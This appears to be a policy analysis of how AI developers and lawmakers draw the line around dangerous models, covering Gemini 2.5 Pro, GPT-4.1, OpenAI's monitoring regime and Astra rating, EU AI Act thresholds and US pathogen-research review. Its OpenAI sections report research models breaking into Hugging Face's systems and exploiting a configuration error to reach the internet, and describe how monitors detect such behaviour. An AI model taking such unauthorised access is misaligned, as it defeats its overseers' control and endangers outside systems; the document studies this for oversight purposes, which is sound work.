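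Finally, someone has to choose the test score that triggers a warning. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a true ability of 60 points, and its test scores scatter around its true ability with a standard deviation of 5. A warning threshold of 60 would miss half of the models whose true ability is exactly 60, while a threshold of 50 would miss only about 2% of them. The lower threshold costs more because half of the models with a true ability of 50 would also reach it and need further tests.

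Small savings at each step can add up to a large gap in oversight. If a company loses 20% of its dangerous models at each of the five steps, independently, it will catch only about a third of them.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and said that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google published the first edition of the model card, a six-page safety report, on 16 April, three weeks after people had started using the model. A later edition, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, calls the March version "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)".

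Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, identified three promises by Google that seemed to apply to the model. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art, including the results of safety evaluations. That October it accepted a G7 code of conduct that calls for public reporting of what models can and cannot do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be open about its risk assessments and outsiders' role in them. Google's own claims about the model's benchmark results made it hard to argue that the White House promise didn't cover it.

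Google told the reporters on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". After the model card appeared, it called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google said it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available. It also said it would report on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline, which gives Google's denial some support. But a safety report is much less useful to the public if it arrives weeks after the model.

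Bankston thought that either Google had not finished its safety tests, or it had finished them and was withholding the results until it released the model to all users. Google's statement supports the second explanation, which would mean that it had delayed disclosure rather than skipped tests. Outsiders had little to check this against. According to Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025), Google had last reported dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model announced that February. It had published no report for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model it had just announced.

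Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" while offering it through its public products, with some limits on use, and making it widely available to American college students. The label postponed the paperwork much more than it limited the public's exposure, so it fits the earlier definition of relabelling. "Experimental" can describe a real difference, for instance when a company lets a few dozen testers try a model under close supervision.

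A longer report followed in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of "a troubling breach of trust", as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. They asked Google to define deployment as when the public can use a model, to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable, and to name the outside testers. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and others had tested Gemini 2.5. If the tests are complete by the time the public can use a model, adopting the lawmakers' definition would take little extra work, since it mainly changes the date of a report that the company has to write anyway.

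In May 2025, Google announced in its *Gemini 2.5* post that it was taking extra time for safety evaluations of Deep Think, a more powerful reasoning mode, and seeking more advice from experts before a wider release. Since September 2025, its framework has also covered large-scale internal use of its most advanced research models.

### GPT-4.1, "not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models that did especially well at programming, on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" (AllSides, 2025). According to Kahn and Nolan, OpenAI's rationale was that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI released those two models two days later, with a safety report.

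OpenAI had a better answer than Google on the White House promise, because the promise covered only models more powerful than the state of the art. It also referred CyberScoop to two of its own texts. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI revised the week of the release, focuses on deployments with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. In a 2023 post on AI governance, it said it would prioritise safety testing for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

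The two texts use very different criteria. Whether a model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold depends on its own capabilities, while its frontier status depends on how it compares with other models. OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests had shown some risks, though below the level that would block release. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that without a report nobody could tell whether GPT-4.1 now exceeded that level. A criterion based on rank also becomes looser as the field advances, because all models behind the newest leader are exempt, including those stronger than last year's leader.

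Testers can reasonably skip some tests on a weaker model if a stronger one has passed them with the same safeguards, because the weaker model will probably pass too and they can spend the time on something else. This holds only if the stronger model is at least as good at every dangerous task, which a higher benchmark average does not establish. GPT-4.1 may well have been harmless, in which case leaving it out was a justified correction to the scope of testing. But OpenAI could have published the comparison in a page or two, and it instead left outsiders to rely on its word.

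OpenAI's current practice still depends on which models it calls "frontier". 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an account of the company's November 2026 safety post, reports that OpenAI publishes capability and safety results in system cards for its frontier models, and that outside parties test the most capable ones. If OpenAI again decided that a new release was not a frontier model, that commitment would not clearly apply.

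### OpenAI's monitoring before and after July 2026

Tests sample a model's behavior under chosen conditions, while monitoring tracks its behavior during training and use. The choice of what to cover matters for both, and monitoring everything is expensive. Until July 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. It considered these the riskiest because they could combine advanced models with tools, sensitive systems and network access. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

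That month, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. The main model involved was a research model, similar in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company had no plans to release. OpenAI had not been monitoring it. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

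A company that monitors only the runs that look most dangerous has to estimate a model's abilities before deciding whether to watch it, and an underestimate removes the monitoring that might have revealed the mistake. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company had been planning since at least December 2025 as though new models could pose a "high" risk. Despite this caution about future products, OpenAI still misjudged a research model.

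In August, OpenAI began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for every model at least as capable as Sol. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. When a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

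OpenAI estimated that monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing power as the model uses to produce the output being monitored, with large differences between workloads. At this rate, monitoring half of a company's model output would add 10% to the total computing power it uses for inference, and monitoring all of it would add 20%. The company therefore saves money on every run it leaves out, whereas a written threshold costs nothing until a model reaches it.

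| Period | What OpenAI monitored |
|---|---|
| Before July 2026 | Mainly internal deployments of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning |
| From August | All reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at Sol level or above |
| From 7 August, for Astra | All inference with tools |
| By November | All inference by frontier models in research, all internal use with tools, and most external use |

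The August rule still does not cover models below Sol's level or training that uses no tools. Someone must also judge whether a model has reached Sol's level, though comparing it with an existing model is easier than predicting whether it will be dangerous. The threshold is roughly the size of the model that escaped, which suggests that OpenAI set it to cover the last accident. A less capable model could still cause another accident if its environment were unusually badly protected.

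Right after the incident, OpenAI also paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, and many workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity had to wait until OpenAI moved them to better-protected systems.

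### Astra's Critical rating

Astra is the clearest case so far of an AI company accepting a risk classification that restricts its own work. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after a few days of evaluations. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules, and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, including training and evaluation.

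Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from beginning to end, given only a broad goal. Words such as "many" and "well-protected" are open to interpretation, and OpenAI had rated every earlier model High or lower, so a company that wanted to avoid a Critical rating could have found grounds to do so.

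OpenAI tested Astra further and made several choices that raised the chance of a Critical finding. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, rather than simply dismissing the score as unreliable. Astra far outperformed Sol on the new test, using two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through both. For the benchmark results, OpenAI used the model version intended for vetted security professionals, because the default version's restrictions could have hidden some of the ability.

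On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, the first it had given. By then it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced features at first. OpenAI warned other users that the new safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

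In the same post, however, OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk" for release. The rating led to weeks of delay and some restrictions, but it did not prevent the product's release. A very high cyber rating may also attract customers who want to find flaws in their own systems. The decision was therefore less of a sacrifice than "Critical" suggests, but it was still a sacrifice, because a High rating would have been less burdensome and would have imposed fewer duties during development.

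### Why OpenAI accepted the cost

The framework is the best explanation for the label. It had defined Critical cyber capability before Astra existed, and it required safeguards during development as well as before release. The timing also supports this explanation, because OpenAI extended monitoring to all of Astra's inference with tools on the day it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating. Without a published definition, staff who wanted to slow down would have had to win an argument about what counts as too dangerous while a decision about the model was pending.

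But the framework doesn't fully explain OpenAI's response. OpenAI had rated Sol only High, yet it now monitored all reinforcement learning with tools at Sol's level. The same framework had been in force when the research model went unmonitored. The broader monitoring and the first pauses followed the Hugging Face incident, which most likely caused them. OpenAI stressed that the new measures were, in Axios' paraphrase, "not simply a reaction" to the breach but part of a general tightening as models improved. Both can be true, though the incident clearly determined when the measures began.

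The incident probably also made the Astra rating easier to accept. OpenAI was already strengthening its isolation and monitoring when the Astra results arrived, so it was going to pay part of the cost of a Critical rating anyway. This lowered S in the earlier model. The incident also raised L, the company's own loss if it left a danger unreviewed, because a second breach by a model with a convenient rating would have damaged OpenAI's reputation far more than the first.

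Outside scrutiny pushed in the same direction. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) describes a wave of concern after security incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and lawmakers stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. OpenAI had also said it would let government agencies and safety organisations test Astra, and an outside tester might have exposed a rating that was too low. But scrutiny alone does not seem to be enough. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic found its models had breached real systems during evaluations and still saw no need to pause. The comparison with OpenAI is imperfect because the two companies' incidents and safeguards differed.

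This evidence suggests that OpenAI used the framework to classify the model, but that the incident determined how much it was willing to spend. A Critical finding would test the framework better if there had been no recent incident, the safeguards were not already half built, and OpenAI was not under outside scrutiny.

### The position in November 2026

OpenAI continued to widen its scope after Astra. In late September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though the company calls that an aspiration. Such a rule would address abilities that appear partway through a run by moving the check from the end of training to points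 along the way.

The wider monitoring had already been tested in practice on 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it closed the gap. Detection was much faster than the human response. A company can monitor every run and still limit the resources it devotes to responding to alerts.

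In the 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, and reviews the safety of both the model and its safeguards before each move. Outside the isolated research environment, a model can reach the internet, internal messages and source code. Before employees can use it there, the company tests how well it follows its developers' intentions and how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour. Internal use now triggers a review even if the model has no release date. During research, staff can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

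EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI had postponed some models that did not yet meet its safety standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra, and that it admits its demand for stronger evidence slows releases. A company bent on narrowing what counts as dangerous would avoid such delays. But OpenAI itself still decides which models count as frontier models and whether the evidence is strong enough to proceed, though its Safety Advisory Group may examine the choices made at each stage and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

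## Compute limits and self-declared exemptions in AI law

OpenAI alone could decide that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model because the company was applying its own definition. Lawmakers need a definition that works for every developer. Some laws set limits on computing power or revenue, which leave developers little to interpret. Others list sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, and let the provider of a listed system declare it harmless. The European Union's AI Act uses both approaches.

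### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. For common model designs, engineers estimate it as

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. A model with 100 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

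The hardware gives a second estimate of training compute. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips at 40% of their peak speed of 10^15 operations a second each. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 operations in 29 days. An inspector can compare both estimates with the developer's cloud bills. The developer also knows the rough total before training begins, whereas a test for dangerous abilities needs a working model, skilled testers and sometimes months.

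### The European presumption

The AI Act uses training compute to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider, usually the company that developed the model and puts it on the market, must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The provider must also notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will.

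A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. The burden of proof is on the developer, as it was in Anthropic's "affirmative case", but here the Commission judges whether the developer has met it.

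The Commission can designate even a model trained with fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

### California and New York add a revenue test

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Any developer of such a model must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also combines thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500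 million in revenue. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead used a threshold of $100 million in spending on training compute.

Revenue is easy to check and shows whether a company can afford the paperwork, but it is a poor measure of danger. A start-up that has raised billions from investors and sells almost nothing could train a model far above 10^26 FLOP without California requiring it to have a safety framework. The old spending test would have covered it. Counting affiliates' revenue does prevent a large company from avoiding the requirement by training its models through a small subsidiary.

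These limits may change. Singer and colleagues write that one choice California faces as it puts SB 53 into practice is which companies the law should cover. The law also requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year.

### What a compute limit misses

Training compute measures effort, and developers can produce a dangerous model with less of it than the legal limits. One way is distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Under the preamble to the AI Act, a model's total includes the computation spent on generating synthetic training data, but the preamble doesn't mention the computation used to train the teacher. New York's legislature tried to address this in its June 2025 text by also covering distilled models that cost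 more than $5 million to train.

Developers also improve models after the initial training. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in ability increasingly come from this later stage, including from letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer, which has brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Later training counts towards the legal total, but computation during use does not, so a model can become much more capable without getting closer to the legal threshold. A short course of later training can also add a dangerous skill, yet may barely raise the total.

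Better methods weaken a fixed limit too. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year, an ability that takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP today would take about 7 × 10^25 next year, below California's threshold, and about 7 × 10^24 in three years, below the European one. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware lets more companies cross 10^25 FLOP with models that have become ordinary. The Commission can adjust the European threshold, and will probably hear complaints both that it misses capable models and that it covers ordinary ones. Raising it would be a correction if models just above it had turned out to be harmless, but would narrow what counts as dangerous if the only reason were that developers found the duties expensive.

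Still, Bengio and colleagues find that larger initial training runs continue to improve models. Compute is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine more closely, as long as someone can add the ones it misses.

### Have developers stayed below on purpose?

A compute limit is a notch because all the duties apply once a model crosses it, and stopping just below it can sacrifice little ability. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute raises a model's ability by 10 points. A developer that cuts a planned run from 1.2 × 10^25 to 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP would lose less than one point and avoid the presumption of systemic risk.

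There seems to be no public evidence that any developer has done this to avoid an AI law. The leading companies have good reason not to. On the same assumption, a company that stayed at 10^25 while its rivals used 10^26 would be 10 points behind. The temptation is greater for a second-tier developer whose next model would be near the limit anyway.

But the lack of evidence is only weak reassurance, because developers rarely publish their training compute. An outside estimate that may be wrong by a factor of two can't show whether a model used 0.99 or 1.2 times the threshold. Even a visible cluster below the threshold could consist partly of companies that under-reported their compute, just as many French employers reporting 49 staff had under-reported their headcount. Chipmakers have designed products to fit under American export limits, so companies do respond to technical limits when enough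 money depends on them.

### The one-third guideline

Many companies adapt models that others have trained, and the law has to specify when the adapter takes on a provider's duties. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggested that this happens when the adaptation takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that uses more than 1 × 10^25 to adapt it becomes the provider of the modified model.

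A company that adds 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP has used nearly enough compute to trigger the presumption of systemic risk for a model built from scratch. If a different company then adds another 0.9 × 10^25, the model has received 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training since it left its original developer, and neither company has become a provider. The amount a company can add without becoming a provider also grows with the compute used to train the original model. If that model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a company could add almost 10^26, which is California's limit.

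Most adaptations are tiny by comparison. A retailer that teaches a model its product catalogue might use 10^20 FLOP, 1/300,000 of the compute used to train the smaller model above. Making thousands of such firms repeat the original developer's safety work would cost a great deal and protect almost nobody, so for them the guideline is a correction. But someone could train away a model's refusals with about as little compute. A better test would also check whether the adapter had weakened the safeguards or added a dangerous ability. This would make checking more expensive, but only for the few adapters who had done either.

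### How a provider exempts itself

The AI Act also regulates systems by what people use them for. Its Annex III lists sensitive uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing, migration and the courts. Providers of these "high-risk" systems must meet detailed requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness.

Article 6(3) takes a listed system out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The provider makes this judgement and must be able to point to at least one of four conditions:

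- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting job applications into a common format.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, and isn't meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by translating the documents.

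The exemption for preparatory work is the loosest of these. A provider could claim it for software that summarises asylum files, even though the official who decides the case may never read what the summary left out.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates personal matters such as their work, health or behaviour. Software that scores job applicants is therefore high-risk even if its provider calls the scores preparatory. This is the strongest protection in the article because it depends far more on what the system does to people than on how the provider describes its purpose.

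A provider can exempt its system without anyone's approval, but it must document the assessment before putting the system on the market, enter the system in an EU database, and show the assessment to national authorities if they ask. Authorities can later overrule the classification and fine a provider that chose it to avoid the requirements.

### How the exemption entered the law

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 treated every listed system as high-risk. Many governments and members of the European Parliament thought this would burden software that had no real effect on anyone. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed to leave out systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament's version of June 2023 covered only listed systems that posed a significant risk. A provider that considered its system safe would have had to notify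 a national authority, which would then have had three months to object. The four conditions came out of negotiations between the two institutions.

In September 2023 more than a hundred civil society organisations asked lawmakers to restore the original rule. They objected that the companies subject to the law would decide whether it applied to them, and would have an obvious interest in deciding that it did not. They also expected legal uncertainty, and expected countries to interpret the law differently. Parliament's legal service criticised the draft conditions that autumn.

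The final act addressed some of these objections with the profiling exception and the database, but it dropped the three-month check. Registration was therefore the only outside control left before a system reached the market. It let others see a provider's bad classification but could not prevent it.

### The Digital Omnibus and the register

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to abolish this registration as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments intended to make the act cheaper to follow. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) described the amendments as "technical in nature" and argued that they would not affect which AI systems the act regulates. The proposal came without an impact assessment.

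That was true of the text, since the four conditions would have stayed the same and providers would still have had to document their assessments. But an authority can't ask for the assessment of a system it doesn't know about. Suppose that complying with the high-risk rules costs a provider €100,000 and the fine for evading them is €1 million. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the expected fine is €200,000 and compliance is cheaper. If the chance drops to 5%, the expected fine is €50,000 and a false declaration is cheaper. Removing the register could therefore have led to fewer systems being treated as high-risk, even with the same definition.

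The savings from ending registration were small. The Commission estimated that the whole proposal would save €297 million to €433 million. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, lists the largest items: about €223 million from relaxing a duty to train staff in AI, €68 million to €204 million from later deadlines, and €2.5 million from concessions to mid-sized companies. That leaves about €4 million for everything else, so ending registration can account for roughly 1% of the total at most.

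Niestadt also records that two associations of telecoms companies supported the change, while consumer and doctors' organisations opposed it. In February 2026, civil society groups wrote to lawmakers asking them to restore the duty. The EU's data protection authorities wanted to keep registration to support public accountability, according to the National Law Review's summary of their joint opinion. An advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups backed most of the Omnibus but thought that a provider's decision to exempt itself should not remain purely internal.

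Parliament and the Council kept the register. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but removes two items from the form.

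| | AI Act of 2024 | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider documents its assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Provider registers the exempted system | Yes | No | Yes |
| Entry names the condition relied on | Yes | No entry | Yes |
| Entry summarises the reasons | Yes | No entry | No |
| Entry lists the countries where the system is available | Yes | No entry | No |
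| Rules for Annex III systems apply from | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |

A regulator or journalist can still learn from the trimmed entry that the system exists and which condition its provider claims, but no longer why the provider claims it. Since the provider has to write a full assessment anyway, leaving out a short summary saves it very little work. Entries for policing, migration and border control systems go into a section that only authorities can read, and the act doesn't even require them to include the condition.

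The register also depends on providers admitting that their product falls under Annex III. A company that denies this never has to register, so the database will be better at exposing doubtful judgements than outright evasion.

### The burden on small firms

The case for self-exemption is strongest for small firms with simple products. Without it, a five-person company that sells a tool for reformatting CVs would need much the same compliance system as one that sells software for ranking candidates. The Commission originally estimated that compliance would cost no more than €10,000 per company, but Niestadt reports that the Commission later accepted that several of its estimates could be too low. If every such firm had to wait three months for an answer, as Parliament once proposed, authorities would spend much of their time on harmless tools.

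This justifies the exemption better than it justifies secrecy about who uses it. In the Commission's consultation, small firms mostly asked for guidance, support tools and simpler procedures rather than changes to the law. They had good reason to ask for help. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards telling companies how to comply, and had published only one by then. Firms that can't tell how much the high-risk label will cost them have more reason to try to avoid it.

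The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly delayed the problem. If she is right, a shorter form will do little to reduce the pressure to claim the Article 6(3) exemption, because that pressure comes from the duties that follow a high-risk label. Lighter duties would reduce the temptation to misclassify, but people affected by the systems would lose some protection.

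Another part of the Omnibus narrows a high-risk category more carefully. The act also treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The new text excludes AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience, as long as these functions are unrelated to safety. This exclusion alone would invite providers to describe a safety function as a convenience, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, whatever its provider says it is for. Article 6(3) has a comparable safeguard only for profiling.

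### What the delay changes

The rules for Annex III systems, including Article 6(3), now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. No provider has yet had to declare an exemption under them, so nobody knows how many will declare one or how often those declarations will be correct.

The delay also gives private-sector providers 16 more months to launch high-risk systems before the rules apply. A system already on the market by then falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Private-sector providers therefore have a reason to avoid calling later changes significant.

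Once declarations begin, the register could help the Commission improve the exemption. The act lets the Commission add or loosen conditions only if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. The Commission must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that this is necessary for protection. Neither change may lower the overall level of protection. However, the Commission will have to gather this evidence from a register that no longer records providers' reasons.

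## United States review of research that makes pathogens more dangerous

From 2017, the US agency that wanted to fund a project on dangerous pathogens decided whether the project needed a special review. It relied largely on a description by the scientists who had applied for the money. The AI Act has a similar arrangement, in which the provider of a system makes the first judgement on whether the system is high-risk. Officials, scientists and members of Congress have argued since 2017 about how broadly to define the pathogen research that needs special review.

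Much of the argument concerns the term "gain-of-function research". It can mean any work that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, such as engineering bacteria to make insulin, or only work likely to produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. People can therefore agree on what a laboratory did and still disagree about whether it was gain-of-function research. In May 2024 Lawrence Tabak, then principal deputy director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, told a House subcommittee that NIH had funded such research in Wuhan in the generic sense of the term, but not the kind that federal rules singled out.

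### The 2014 funding pause

On 17 October 2014 the U.S. government stopped releasing new money for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause covered every influenza virus, even the mild ones. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* links the decision to a series of safety incidents at federal laboratories.

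A small change of wording could have made the pause much narrower. *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for lawmakers, describes the pause as covering projects intended to make a virus more dangerous. On that reading, it would not have covered a project likely to do so as a side effect.

The government also allowed exceptions. Tests on naturally occurring viruses could continue unless researchers expected the tests to make the viruses more dangerous, and the head of an agency could exempt a project that public health or national security urgently required. NIH first halted 21 projects and later let 10 of them go ahead, including work on laboratory animals for testing MERS treatments. The numbers alone don't show whether the initial halt was too broad or NIH, which wanted the research done, released too many projects.

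### The definition of 2017

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, adopted a permanent review system. HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) is usually called P3CO, short for Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight.

HHS defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one that was likely both to spread easily, widely and uncontrollably among people and to be highly virulent, causing significant illness or death. It was "enhanced" if it resulted from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. Pathogens found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were.

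P3CO covered more pathogens than the pause, but they had to be much more dangerous to qualify. The pause had applied to research that made an influenza virus somewhat more harmful in mammals, while under P3CO the resulting pathogen had to be a likely pandemic threat to people. Requiring high virulence was a weakness, because a fairly mild disease can kill more people than a severe one if it spreads further. A virus that infects a billion people and kills 0.5% of them causes five million deaths, while one that infects a million and kills 30% causes 300,000.

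HHS also entirely excluded surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing samples, and the development and production of vaccines, which can require strains that grow unusually well. Both exclusions protect valuable work that is mostly low-risk, so they look largely like corrections to an overly broad definition. But they depend on why someone modified a pathogen instead of on what the pathogen can do. The same modified virus could count as enhanced in a basic research project but not in a vaccine project, which gave applicants a reason to emphasise vaccines.

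Under the framework, HHS and the White House science office could remove a pathogen from the category only by joint decision, after consulting the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Agriculture and Justice. They also had to base the decision on new information about risks or benefits. Leaving a project out of the category in the first place was far easier, because the funding agency could do it alone.

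### Who decided what to refer

Independent experts first judged whether a proposal was scientifically sound. For each proposal it was considering paying for, the funding agency then decided whether the work was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Only proposals that met this description went to a department-level review group, which included experts in fields such as safety, security, law and ethics. The group applied eight criteria and recommended against any project that failed one of them. For example, the benefits to society had to justify the risks, and there could be no safer method that was equally effective.

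It was practical for the agency to make the first decision because its staff understood the science and already read the proposals. The NIH institute responsible for infectious diseases awarded about $3.9 billion in research grants in the 2021 fiscal year, far more grants than a part-time committee could examine.

By the time staff considered a referral, they had a proposal that experts had praised and that the agency might want to fund. Referring it meant delay, more paperwork and possibly rejection. The applicants faced the same problems, and staff relied on the applicants' own description of the work. People who might be harmed by a laboratory accident had no part in the decision, and the HHS group saw only what the agency sent it.

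NIH sent the review group very few proposals. A letter from the Office of Senator Rick Scott cites reports that the group reviewed only three grants in its existence. NIH may have been avoiding reviews, but it's also possible that few scientists wanted to do work this dangerous, or that applicants redesigned their projects to make them safer, which is what a review trigger should encourage. To tell which, an outsider would need to see the borderline proposals that staff didn't send and their reasons, which the framework did not require NIH to publish.

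### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

One borderline case became public. The Intercept (2023) reported that EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, received nearly $8 million in NIH grants between May 2014 and July 2021 and used some of the money to help fund coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The funding later became part of the argument over the origin of COVID-19. Whether NIH classified the research correctly depends on what it could reasonably have expected when it made the decision, so the classification can be judged without settling where the virus came from.

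NIH decided that the research did not involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen and was not reasonably anticipated to create one, so it did not refer the grant to HHS. It still added a special condition to the awards, requiring EcoHealth to notify NIH immediately if virus growth in an experiment met a specified benchmark. Letters from 2016, released later, show that NIH staff had asked EcoHealth whether the earlier funding pause applied to its work. EcoHealth argued that the pause did not apply and proposed a similar condition.

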